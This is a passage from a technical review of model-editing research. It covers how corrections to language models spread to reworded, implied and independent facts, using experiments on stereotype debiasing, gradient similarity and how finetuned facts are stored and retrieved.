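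Without ChainEdit, the models did badly even on questions whose intermediate facts they knew, so missing facts don't explain the low scores. When Dong and colleagues kept only these questions, logical generalisation was 19.5% with plain MEMIT-Merge and 71.0% with ChainEdit. In another test, they put the intermediate fact in the prompt, and accuracy on two-step questions without ChainEdit rose from 33.2% to 68.4%. This suggests the model could use the edited fact once it no longer had to recall the other one, but the added fact often contains the answer, so the model may have copied it.

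The person who requested the edit never mentioned Alice's mother, so the system as a whole extended the correction to a fact that wasn't in the request. But it did so by editing the derived fact about her directly into the model's weights, so a right answer about her isn't evidence that the first edit spread. Dong and colleagues also looked for rules about the relations that RippleEdits uses, so the gain may be smaller for relations that have no rules prepared in advance.

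Rules don't always determine what should change. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule doesn't determine whose father is correct. ChainEdit can store both possibilities and let a user or another program choose.

The two-step questions are a better test of whether the extra edits help with consequences that the system didn't insert, although some of these questions may overlap with the derived facts. On the two-step questions, ChainEdit added about 9 points with LoRA finetuning but only 3 with MEMIT.

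## Does editing out some stereotypes weaken others?

Editing a fact can disturb answers to unrelated questions, but there is little reason to expect it to correct them. Stereotypes looked like an exception in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which edited them with the same methods. After edits to stereotypes about race, the model also preferred fewer of the unedited stereotypes about gender, religion and professions.

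### Turning a stereotype into an edit

Yan and colleagues took pairs of sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark that crowd workers wrote. One pair describes a guitarist who "looked so cool playing for the audience" and one who "looked so nerdy". The first is the more stereotyped sentence. A model counts as biased on a pair if

$$P(x_{\text{more}})>P(x_{\text{less}})$$

where $x_{\text{more}}$ is the more stereotyped sentence and $x_{\text{less}}$ the other one. The edit tries to reverse this by making $x_{\text{less}}$ more probable. It treats the text up to the subject ("The guitarist") as the question and the rest of the sentence as the new answer.

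An edit about Canada's capital has a right answer, but "nerdy" is no truer of guitarists than "cool", and a fair model would presumably find the two about equally likely. Yan and colleagues nevertheless count any reversal of the model's preference as a success, even if the model now strongly prefers "nerdy". The new answers are also about ten tokens long, compared with one or two in most factual edits, and many of their tokens (such as those in "playing for the audience") have nothing to do with the stereotype.

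### The test with seven editors

Yan and colleagues kept only pairs on which the model was biased, so its success rate before editing was 0%. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights, this left 929 pairs to edit. Two of the seven editors, SERAC and IKE, do not change the model's weights. SERAC stores edits in a memory and sends related inputs to a second model, and IKE is a form of in-context editing. The table shows results (in %) for one edit at a time.

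| Editor | New sentence beats the stereotyped one | New sentence beats all rewordings of the stereotyped one | Rewordings of the new sentence beat all those of the stereotyped one | Unrelated facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 40.04 | 44.03 | 1.72 | 97.25 |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 3.78 | 20.86 | 0.00 | 98.57 |
| MEND | 91.71 | 81.38 | 6.24 | 96.73 |
| ROME | 95.80 | 94.62 | 4.95 | 97.38 |
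| MEMIT | 94.19 | 88.16 | 3.12 | 98.82 |
| SERAC | 99.25 | 97.95 | 2.80 | 99.62 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 74.32 |

Five of the seven editors succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the smaller GPT2-XL, only SERAC and IKE exceeded 90%. ROME reached 82.27%, and MEND failed on every pair.

The edits did not carry over reliably to rewordings of the new sentence. The score in the fourth column is very strict, though, because all three rewordings of the new sentence must be more probable than all three rewordings of the stereotyped one. If the six were ranked at random, this would happen 5% of the time, so ROME's 4.95% is about what a model with no preference between the rewordings would get. A single rewording of the new sentence may have been more probable than a stereotyped one much more often.

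When Yan and colleagues applied the edits one after another, success on the edited pairs fell to about 40% after several hundred edits with every method they tested except SERAC (they didn't test IKE this way). Most methods also damaged unrelated knowledge. Making all 929 edits by finetuning left only 1.36% of the answers to unrelated factual prompts unchanged. Restricting each edit to the more informative words of the sentence raised finetuning's success rate from 40.44% to 71.13%, but still left only 8.86% of those answers unchanged.

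They then edited pairs of one type and tested the model on all four. These are the success rates (in %) for ROME on LLaMA-2.

| Type edited | Race | Gender | Religion | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 45.80 | 33.63 | 25.00 | 34.04 |
| Gender | 36.90 | 42.48 | 27.27 | 30.87 |
| Religion | 35.37 | 33.63 | 36.36 | 38.52 |
| Profession | 37.91 | 32.74 | 20.45 | 44.06 |

ROME reversed the model's preference on 20 to 39% of the pairs from types of stereotype it had not edited. Other editors had similar effects, and Yan and colleagues conclude that debiasing generalises across types.

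Oddly, though, the edited types did only slightly better than the others. With MEMIT, edits about religion even reversed a smaller share of the religion pairs (31.82%) than of the pairs of each other type (34 to 36%), although there were only 44 religion pairs, so each one changes the result by more than two percentage points. Because the model started out biased on every pair, choosing between the sentences at random would reverse 50% of them, which is better than any result in the table.

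### Aiming for equal probabilities

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, try to make the two sentences equally probable instead of reversing the preference. Like MEND, their method BiasEdit trains small networks to compute the weight changes. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{KL}(P_s\|P_a)+\mathrm{KL}(P_a\|P_s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_m^{\text{old}}\|P_m^{\text{new}})$$

Here $P_s$ and $P_a$ are the edited model's probabilities for a stereotyped sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", and for the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". The first two terms are smallest when the model assigns the same probabilities to both. The last term discourages changes to the model's probabilities for a meaningless version ($P_m$), such as one with "fish".

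The usual measure is the *stereotype score*, the share of pairs on which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence. The ideal is 50%. BiasEdit lowered Llama 3's score from 72.25% to 49.18% for gender, from 65.01% to 53.51% for race and from 60.87% to 51.13% for religion. But the program edited these same pairs before measuring the score, so the result shows only that the editor can handle new requests, as with MEND. Its results on CrowS-Pairs, another set of paired sentences, are limited in the same way.

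Xu and colleagues also tested synonyms of the key words. In 8 of 12 combinations of model and bias type, the stereotype score ended closer to 50%. Mistral's gender score moved further from 50%, going from 48.20% to 58.17%.

Editing also made the models less able to distinguish meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. The *language modelling score* is the share of comparisons in which a model gives the meaningful sentence a higher probability. Llama 3's score fell by 10 to 13 points. When Xu and colleagues removed the last term of the loss, GPT2-medium's language modelling score fell by 52 to 62 points, yet its stereotype score for gender was 52.55%, close to the ideal. A completely random language model gets a perfect stereotype score, as Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) had pointed out in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*.

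### Groups left out of the correction

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, used a measure that penalises such damage. They debiased ten models for one type of stereotype at a time and tested all four types, using BiasEdit and three methods that leave the weights unchanged. Their main measure combines the language modelling score (LMS) with the stereotype score (SS):

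$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

A model with a language modeling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72, while a model that scores 50 on both gets 50. The combined score improved significantly for the targeted type of stereotype in 20.6% of the experiments and got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on other types.

Some untargeted stereotypes did weaken. The three largest reductions all came from BiasEdit, but in one of them the language modelling score dropped by more than 20%. Chand and colleagues attribute the spread to overlapping representations of gender, race, religion and profession. That would explain why editing one type affects another, but it isn't a reason to expect an improvement. Religion had both the largest gains and the largest losses, perhaps partly because the test had only 78 examples for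 it.

BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark about social groups, avoids the problem with coin tossing because each question has three options and a right answer. Half the questions give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown" or similar. The other half include the facts needed to answer. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, 2026) used preference optimisation to train three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on BBQ's gender questions, then tested them on questions about other attributes, such as age and religion.

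Accuracy rose for every attribute, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5. A drift towards chance can't produce these gains. Most of the gain came from questions whose text contained the answer, so the models may have learned to rely on the text more than they learned to drop stereotypes. Mistral also gave more answers in the required format. On questions with too little information, the average gain was only about 3 points, and accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about content from what they learned about format.

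### The cost in factual accuracy

Treating groups equally can conflict with facts about individuals. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability in every sentence about a physicist would do worse on sentences about Marie Curie. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Bias Mitigation from the Perspective of Knowledge Editing*, criticise earlier debiasing methods for ignoring such facts. Their alternative, Fairness Stamp, adjusts individual biased associations. A follow-up, *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), describes how the method adds a few trainable weights to one layer. These weights are trained both to narrow the gap between, for example, the model's probabilities that a nurse is a woman and that a doctor is, and to preserve the model's other knowledge.

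How much factual accuracy a model loses when it is debiased depends heavily on the method. Xie and Lukasiewicz debiased BERT and GPT-2 for gender by training them on Wikipedia text plus copies with words like "he" and "she" swapped. When they trained all the weights, top-1 accuracy on LAMA-TREx, the benchmark that Kang and Choi later used for factual debiasing, fell from 29.48% to 26.93% for BERT and from 9.36% to 7.76% for GPT-2. When they trained only small added layers, GPT-2 scored 9.35%. A few scores on other fact collections rose, probably because Wikipedia contains many facts.

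*Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of removing biased answers to BBQ questions. Gradient ascent, the crudest, trains a model to make the biased answers less probable. The paper's own method, SDU, first finetunes a separate copy of the model on biased answers to find the weights that matter most for them. It then finetunes the original on fair answers and uses the differences in its internal activations to adjust mainly those weights. The table gives accuracy (in %) for Mistral with 7 billion weights.

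| Method | BBQ | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.33 | 65.06 | 58.32 |
| Finetuning on fair answers | 83.35 | 63.61 | 54.18 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.18 | 50.91 | 22.98 |
| SDU | 90.94 | 64.11 | 54.28 |

Gradient ascent lowered the TriviaQA score by 14 points and the MMLU score to below the 25% expected from guessing. SDU lowered the TriviaQA score by only about one point. TriviaQA is the closest of these tests to plain recall, so debiasing needn't destroy factual knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested for bias only on questions from BBQ, the source of their training data, so the result doesn't show that the correction extends to other kinds of stereotype.

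### A shared direction or general damage?

Correcting some stereotypes might weaken others because each edit, whether about guitarists or a religious group, makes the model favour a less expected description. If the network represents "expected for this group" as one direction among its internal vectors, many edits could push the same way and weaken stereotypes that were not edited. Edits to independent facts, such as the capitals of Canada and Australia, have no such shared effect, because one must produce Ottawa and the other Canberra.

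The other possibility is that the edits damage the model, so that its preferences drift towards chance. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the other one. An edit elsewhere changes it to

$$m'=m-s+\varepsilon$$

where $s$ is a shift common to all stereotypes and $\varepsilon$ is random disturbance. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares pairs that start at $m=0.5$, where the model prefers the stereotype, with pairs that start at $m=-0.5$.

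| Common shift $s$ | Stereotyped preferences that reverse | Other preferences that become stereotyped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% |

Yan and colleagues' cross-type test contains only pairs of the first kind. Random disturbance alone could therefore produce figures like theirs, and the test would not detect any new stereotyped preferences.

After the edits, Yan and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 on CrowS-Pairs, which includes both kinds. They also tested it on OpenBookQA, which covers science knowledge, and WinoGrande, which has two options per question.

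| Editor | CrowS-Pairs stereotype score | OpenBookQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.91 | 31.40 | 69.14 |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 64.78 | 31.33 | 68.56 |
| MEND | 52.69 | 15.20 | 50.72 |
| ROME | 47.47 | 14.53 | 50.07 |
| MEMIT | 42.12 | 14.87 | 50.75 |

MEND, ROME and MEMIT reduced the stereotype score a lot, but they also lowered WinoGrande accuracy to chance. The limited finetuning preserved both abilities but barely reduced the score. In the cross-type test, its edits about race reversed 11 to 22% of the pairs of other types. If all those reversals had been away from the stereotype and had carried over to CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype score should have fallen by about 7 to 15 points instead of 2. This suggests that the edits weakened some stereotypes and strengthened others, although the two benchmarks contain different sentences.

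MEMIT's stereotype score of 42.12% is harder to explain as damage, because random drift alone should not take the score clearly below 50%. A common shift could explain it, but so could a damaged model's preference for some incidental feature of the less stereotyped sentences, such as their wording.

*CogBias* (2026) includes the kind of control that the stereotype experiments lack, though it studies cognitive biases rather than stereotypes. It extracts a direction for each of four families of bias and uses it to steer the model's internal vectors. Directions from one family worked almost as well on the others, but their effects were not significantly different from those of random directions or directions at right angles to the learned ones. The paper therefore attributes the effect to general perturbation rather than to a direction that the biases share.

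A similar control for stereotypes would apply the same number of equally large edits to neutral sentences of similar length. A third set of edits could make the more stereotyped sentences more probable. If stereotypes share a direction, the neutral edits should have little effect and the third set should strengthen unedited stereotypes. If stereotypes weaken because editing damages the model, all three sets should move the stereotype score towards 50%. Researchers would need to include pairs on which the model was not initially biased, and record the average change in $m$ as well as the number of reversals. They should also measure the effect after the first few edits, while the model still answers factual questions as it did before.

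## Why do corrections so often stay where they were made?

Corrections often carry over to reworded versions of the same fact, and less reliably to facts it implies. Answers about independent facts have seldom clearly improved, except after reinforcement learning. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but most apply to only one or two of these three kinds of fact.

### Independent facts carry no information about one another

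Someone who learns that Canada's capital is Ottawa still has no idea which city is Australia's capital. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) turns this observation into a definition. It calls facts arbitrary if even a learner that has seen all the training data can't infer which of the unseen ones are likely to be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which the right answers are random and independent from one prompt to the next, and gives birthdays as an example. In symbols,

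$$P(o\mid q,D)=P(o\mid q)$$

where $D$ is the set of corrected facts and $o$ is a possible answer to a question $q$ outside that set. The equation describes the facts and not the model, so no training method can get around it.

If accuracy on such questions rises anyway, the extra right answers need another source. Either the model had already stored them in pretraining, or the corrections taught it which answers are common. (Strictly, the equation holds only for a learner that already knows how common each answer is.)

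This puts a limit on what a correction can achieve. Suppose a model answers a share $k$ of the held-out questions from memory, has stored the answers to a further share $h$ without producing them, and knows nothing useful about the rest. If its guesses succeed at a rate of $g$, the highest accuracy it can reach is

$$k+h+(1-k-h)\,g$$

With $k=40\%$, $h=20\%$ and $g=10\%$, the limit is 64%. A correction that only taught the model to guess would bring it to 46%.

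Most results on independent facts fit this account. Kazemi and colleagues removed half the gain from finetuning just by making the training answers equally common, and reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to give answers they already gave occasionally. But the account can't explain failures on reworded and implied facts, because the correction does determine those answers.

But many real facts aren't arbitrary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes this and finds no statistical reason why a model must get systematic facts wrong. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, give the example of Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. Her native language is probably French, even if no text mentions it.

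To test inferences of this kind, the researchers built new relations out of old ones. They assigned a random animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe and a zebra to Asia, and made each city's emblem show its continent's animal. They finetuned models on sentences about an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Paris shows a crab, without stating the rule, and asked about the emblem of Munich. They repeated this with 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights.

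Corrections carried over to held-out subjects much better for some relations than for others. To predict which, Mehri and Schütze used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to extract the original answer (Europe) from the network's internal vector for the subject's name. They trained the probe on the model before finetuning. Within each model, the probe's accuracy on a relation correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the finetuned model's accuracy on held-out subjects. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original relation, how often the subjects occur in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training subjects. A model may therefore reliably answer that Munich is in Europe and still fail to use that fact when it learns something new.

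So whether two facts are independent depends partly on what the model has already stored. The emblem of Paris is evidence about the emblem of Munich only if the model can tell that both cities are on the same continent. This narrows the independence argument but doesn't refute it. Mehri and Schütze designed their relations so that a stored fact would determine each new one, whereas nothing a model knows about Canada and Australia makes "Ottawa" evidence for "Canberra".

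### The correction leaves other answers open

Ye and colleagues give a formal version of their argument that an edit request doesn't determine a model's other answers. Let $p$ be a distribution that contains only the requested statement, "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", and let $P_{\theta'}$ be the edited model. The edit fits its target perfectly when

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,P_{\theta'}]=0$$

A question $z$ about the river on which Canada's capital stands doesn't occur in the request, so $p(z)=0$ and the model's answer to it doesn't affect the fit. One edited model may name the Ottawa River and another the Don, and both satisfy the equation. Ye and colleagues call this *non-identifiability*, since the data aren't enough to tell which of the fitting models the developer wants.

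Suppose a toy model scores the answer "Ottawa" by adding $w_1$ if the question mentions Canada and $w_2$ if it asks for a capital. The edit requires Ottawa to score 2 when the question asks for Canada's capital, so any two weights that add up to 2 satisfy this requirement. The table shows Ottawa's score on three questions.

| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Canada's capital | Canada's currency | Australia's capital |
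|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If training starts from zero and adjusts both weights at the same rate, it ends at 1 and 1. If $w_1$ learns three times as fast, training ends at 1.5 and 0.5, and Ottawa's score rises more on other questions about Canada. Ottawa scores 2 on the edited question either way. In this example, the learning rates are part of the *inductive bias*, which is anything that favours one solution over others that fit equally well.

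Ye and colleagues' experiment with MEMIT shows that the learning rate matters in real editing methods too. MEMIT normally searches for its new internal vector at a learning rate of 0.5 for at most 25 steps, then clamps the vector's length if it is too long. Even after the clamp, the vectors' lengths remained abnormal. PRUNE, AlphaEdit and many other methods inherited the high learning rate, which seemed harmless because the edits succeeded and ran quickly.

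Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 and allowing 100 steps gave the vectors normal lengths, which was enough for plain MEMIT to beat MEMIT-LTI on every measure in the comparison. MEMIT-LTI adds three groups of constraints, one for each stage of recall, but it kept the old, untested learning rate.

The comparison measured whether the edit worked and how often its new answer replaced the right answer to other questions. It shows that the learning rate affects this unwanted spread, but not that a lower rate makes a model infer more of the edit's consequences.

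Non-identifiability also applies to cases where edits do carry over. Rewordings don't occur in the edit request either, yet after ROME and MEMIT edits the new answer was more probable than the old one on 95 to 99% of them, in all four models that Ye and colleagues tested. Pretraining also leaves infinitely many solutions open, yet models learn a great deal from it that carries over to new text. The argument explains why no edit is guaranteed to carry over, but not why edits usually carry over to rewordings and not to implied facts, because that depends on the biases of the particular method and model. ROME and MEMIT, for instance, attach the new answer to the subject's name, which most rewordings repeat. Ye and colleagues think a model's ability to combine facts can supply a better bias, and they cite their results with chat questions as evidence.

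### Learning which words go together

Zhang, Li and Wu argue that corrections often fail to spread because models are biased towards learning which words occur together. Once a model can predict an answer from the words that usually appear with it, there is almost no error left from which to learn how the answer and those words are related.

They tested this by finetuning Llama 3 and Gemma on invented facts about countries, their capitals and the animals those capitals are famous for. For example, Andoria's capital is Copperton, which is famous for lions. One set of training texts stated each fact plainly in ten wordings, while the other only implied the facts. For example, an indirect passage might give London, Paris and Rome one colour each, with green for Paris, then say that France's capital is green. London and Rome appear with France as often as Paris does, so counting words doesn't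 reveal the capital. The table gives accuracy (in %) for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

| Test | Plain statements | Indirect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Choice between several answers | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison, such as which city's animal runs faster | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two-step question | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The two models do equally well on the direct question, but their results differ greatly on the other tests. Models trained on plain statements also assigned the capital's name about the same probability after "is not" as after "is". Using a larger model didn't help, since Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 35.0% on two-step questions after training on plain statements and 91.2% after training on indirect ones.

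Zhang, Li and Wu then restored the finetuned weights to their old values, layer by layer, to find which layers were responsible. In models trained on plain statements, answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the network. In models trained on indirect statements, both depended on the lowest third. They conclude that the middle layers mainly store co-occurrence and that only the lowest third stores the association.

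This suggested a remedy for ordinary text, which they call *active forgetting*. They finetune the model as usual, reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their pretrained weights, and finetune again on the same text. The reset removes most of the learned co-occurrence, so the training error rises and the lower layers can learn from it again. The table compares this method with ordinary finetuning and with training only the lower layers, again for the smaller Llama 3. The last two columns use real facts, from recent additions to Wikipedia and from Wikipedia articles.

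| Training on plain text | Invented facts, multiple choice | Invented facts, two steps | Recent facts, several steps | Articles, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 58.2 | 38.8 | 61.3 | 30.9 |
| Lower layers only | 51.2 | 40.5 | 59.6 | 30.1 |
| Active forgetting | 71.3 | 51.2 | 66.2 | 33.0 |

Rewriting the recent facts as indirect statements worked even better, with a score of 74.6% on questions that take several steps. Active forgetting produced small gains on real facts, of 5 and 2 points.

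If a correction teaches a model only which words occur together, it should carry over to rewordings that ask for the fact directly but fail on negations, reversals and questions that take several steps. It should also do nothing for independent facts, since the words in one fact rarely predict the answer to another. Kang and Choi's debiased finetuning, which changed only the choice of training facts, likewise made no difference to answers about held-out facts.

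The comparison between plain and indirect statements may be confounded. An indirect passage lists several candidates and makes the model follow a clue to the right one, which is good practice for multiple-choice and two-step questions. Some of the gain might come from this practice rather than from better memory of the facts.

The division between layers isn't fixed. Training only the lower layers brought no clear benefit, and Zhang, Li and Wu suspect that those layers learn co-occurrence when they are the only ones trained. Co-occurrence also can't explain the results of Lin and colleagues' reversal experiments.

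### How far a change spreads

A change to a model's weights affects every question that uses those weights. How much one correction affects another answer therefore depends on whether the two would change the weights in similar ways. Let $g_x$ be the gradient for the corrected fact, meaning the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of its answer fastest, and let $g_y$ be the gradient for another fact. A small training step of size $\eta$ along $g_x$ changes the log-probability of the other answer by approximately

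$$\eta\, g_x\cdot g_y=\eta\,\|g_x\|\,\|g_y\|\cos(g_x,g_y)$$

If the cosine is near zero, the other answer hardly changes. If it is negative, the correction makes the other answer less probable.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used nearly the same cosine to predict the success of edits on implied facts. Their measure, GradSim, takes the gradients of the probabilities themselves, which point in the same directions as those of the log-probabilities:

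$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Researchers edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT, using facts from RippleEdits. They measured success on related questions by sampling 50 answers to each and by recording how much the edit raised the right answer's probability. GradSim correlated positively with success, with correlations of up to 0.85.

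The measure also helps explain some strange errors. After an edit taught the models that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the fact and its negation were very similar, so the new answer spread to the negation, where it was wrong. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model might also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", because the edit's gradient was closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the one for "Arabic". In the bilingual model Baichuan, by contrast, the gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese had almost nothing in common, and edits in one language mostly failed in the other.

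GradSim has some problems as an explanation, though. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Their data points also fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if gradient similarity predicts little within each one. GradSim also showed no significant correlation with changes to answers that should have stayed the same. If gradient similarity determines how far a change spreads, it should predict these unwanted changes too.

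Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, predicted unwanted changes better than GradSim did, without using gradients. Their measure is the cosine between two facts' internal vectors, taken at the end of the subject's name in a single middle layer. They compared it with how much an edit changed the model's answers on other facts, across three models and five editing methods. The rank correlations were 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. Some edits changed answers on logically unrelated facts, such as an edit about politics that changed an answer about music. They chose test pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, which probably made the correlations higher than random pairs would have.

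The two measures are more closely related than they look. For one layer and one token, a gradient is the product $\delta u^{\top}$ that MEND also uses, where $u$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the change in its output that would make the answer more probable. The cosine between two such gradients is then exactly

$$\cos(g_x,g_y)=\cos(u_x,u_y)\,\cos(\delta_x,\delta_y)$$

A correction disturbs another fact more strongly when the two have similar inputs, and the disturbance helps when they also have similar desired outputs. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for an edit to Canada's capital.

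| Question | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of desired outputs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city serves as Canada's seat of government? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| On which river does Canada's capital stand? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The correction disturbs the river question nearly as much as it disturbs the rewording, but helps it very little. This may be why Baser and colleagues' measure did so well, since it resembles the input similarity and they counted changes in any direction. It also fits a finding in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) that edits spread correctly to related facts most often when the inputs were moderately similar. When the inputs were very similar but the related facts needed different answers, edits could spread correctly less often.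 Unwanted changes became more frequent as similarity increased. These results are also correlations.

For independent facts, the number of corrections matters. Suppose each correction overlaps with a held-out fact by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a single correction, the random variation is ten times as large as the average. Over 10,000 corrections, the averages add up to 100 and the random parts to about 10, provided the random parts are independent and the steps are small. An effect too weak to notice in one correction could therefore be important in finetuning or reinforcement learning on thousands of facts. The accumulated effect can also be harmful, like the drift of attention away from subjects' names that Ghosal and colleagues described.

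### Different routes for storing and retrieving a fact

A model may also learn the association properly but store it where a later question doesn't reach it. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, using short biographies of 10,000 invented people. They finetuned one copy of Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people. For another copy, they mixed the biographies and questions together from the start. They then asked both copies about the other half of the people, whose biographies had appeared in training without any questions about them.

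The copy trained in two stages answered 35.9% of these questions correctly, and the copy with mixed training answered 74.7%. Both could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, so the two-stage copy hadn't forgotten them. For Pythia, another model of similar size, the scores were 10.5% with two-stage training and 48.9% with mixed training.

In a March 2026 follow-up with the same title, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues report the Llama scores (in %) for each detail, in the order the details appear in the biographies.

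| Detail | Two stages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9 | 89.0 |
| Birth city | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| University | 21.7 | 79.4 |
| Job | 19.1 | 74.5 |
| Employer | 16.4 | 64.8 |
| Blood type | 31.3 | 51.3 |

With two-stage training, accuracy falls sharply after the first detail. Blood type is probably an exception because there are so few types to guess from. In the follow-up, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues traced the drop to the network's internal states. They trained a linear probe to read a person's job from the state that a question produces, then applied it to the state that the biography produces just before it mentions the job. In the two-stage model, the probe did much worse on the biography. When they kept only the biography's sentence about the job, the difference shrank to less than 10 points, so the mismatch comes mainly from the long text before the fact and much less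 from the change from statement to question. Zhou and colleagues similarly found models that could recall a fact only after the passage that had preceded it in training.

In the 2025 paper, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues identified the weights that both the biographies and the questions had influenced most, less than 2% of the total, and reset them to their pretrained values. Accuracy fell from 74.7% to 8.7% in the mixed model, but only from 35.9% to 29.2% in the two-stage model. Resetting the same number of random weights didn't have a comparable effect. Mixed training apparently leads the model to use the same weights to store a fact and to answer questions about it.

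These tests use reworded facts, since the models had read every answer in a biography. But the model learned how to answer through questions about other people, so training on some facts made independent facts easier to retrieve, provided the model had stored them. Jang and colleagues found the same for forms of request, and reinforcement learning may work similarly.

To work out an implied fact, the model also has to combine the stored fact with another one. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) finetuned six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on biomedical and academic facts that the models hadn't known. Afterwards the models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of the questions that required combining two of them.

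To see whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues copied the internal vector for the name in the question from one layer and inserted it at another while the same model processed the same question, so no outside information was added. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18 and 54%, or 2.2 to 6.2 times the original figure. The most useful vectors came from early or late layers and worked when inserted in the middle ones. Dai and colleagues infer that finetuning stores new facts in places that are good enough for direct recall, but that the middle layers, where facts are combined, don't receive them in a usable form.

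Controls suggest that an arbitrary change to the network would not have worked as well. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights answered 12.4% of the chained biomedical questions without help, 19.4% with a vector from an unrelated fact and 50.4% with its own relocated vector. It answered 39.0% when told to reason in writing, so written steps can provide much of the same benefit. The figures for relocated vectors are upper limits, because Dai and colleagues chose the layers after seeing which ones worked best.

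Their training method avoids this problem. It adds a penalty for the distance between the name's vector at a middle layer, $h_{\text{mid}}$, and its vector at a later layer, $h_{\text{late}}$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{\|h_{\text{mid}}-h_{\text{late}}\|^2}{\|h_{\text{late}}\|^2}$$

Training treats $h_{\text{late}}$ as fixed, so the penalty pulls the middle layer towards the later one. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models, while direct recall was unaffected. The relative depths were the same in every model, and no vectors were moved during the test.

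None of these experiments corrected a mistake, because the biographies were about invented people and Dai and colleagues chose facts that the models didn't know. A model that answers Toronto for Canada's capital already has an old answer that competes with the new one, and improving its retrieval of stored facts could make either answer easier to retrieve. Jang and colleagues also caution that the internal state they studied doesn't explain every failure to retrieve a fact.

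### Which explanations compete

The independence argument and non-identifiability are compatible with the other explanations, because neither depends on how a network works inside. Non-identifiability yields specific predictions only when combined with them.

Researchers disagree most clearly about why a model can repeat some facts but not use them. Zhang, Li and Wu believe that such a model has mostly learned which words occur together, whereas Dai and colleagues believe that it has stored usable information in the wrong layers. Moving vectors to other layers worked, which supports Dai and colleagues, at least for their chained questions, because the move couldn't recover information that the network lacked. But both groups could be right about different facts, and they agree that once a model can recall a fact directly, its training error almost disappears and learning stops before the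 fact becomes useful elsewhere.

Shared gradients are consistent with either view. In mixed training, the gradients from biographies and questions pointed in similar directions throughout, while in two-stage training they agreed much less. So far, the similarity of internal vectors has predicted side effects better than gradient similarity has.

| Explanation | Reworded facts | Implied facts | Independent facts | Relation to the other explanations |
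|---|---|---|---|---|
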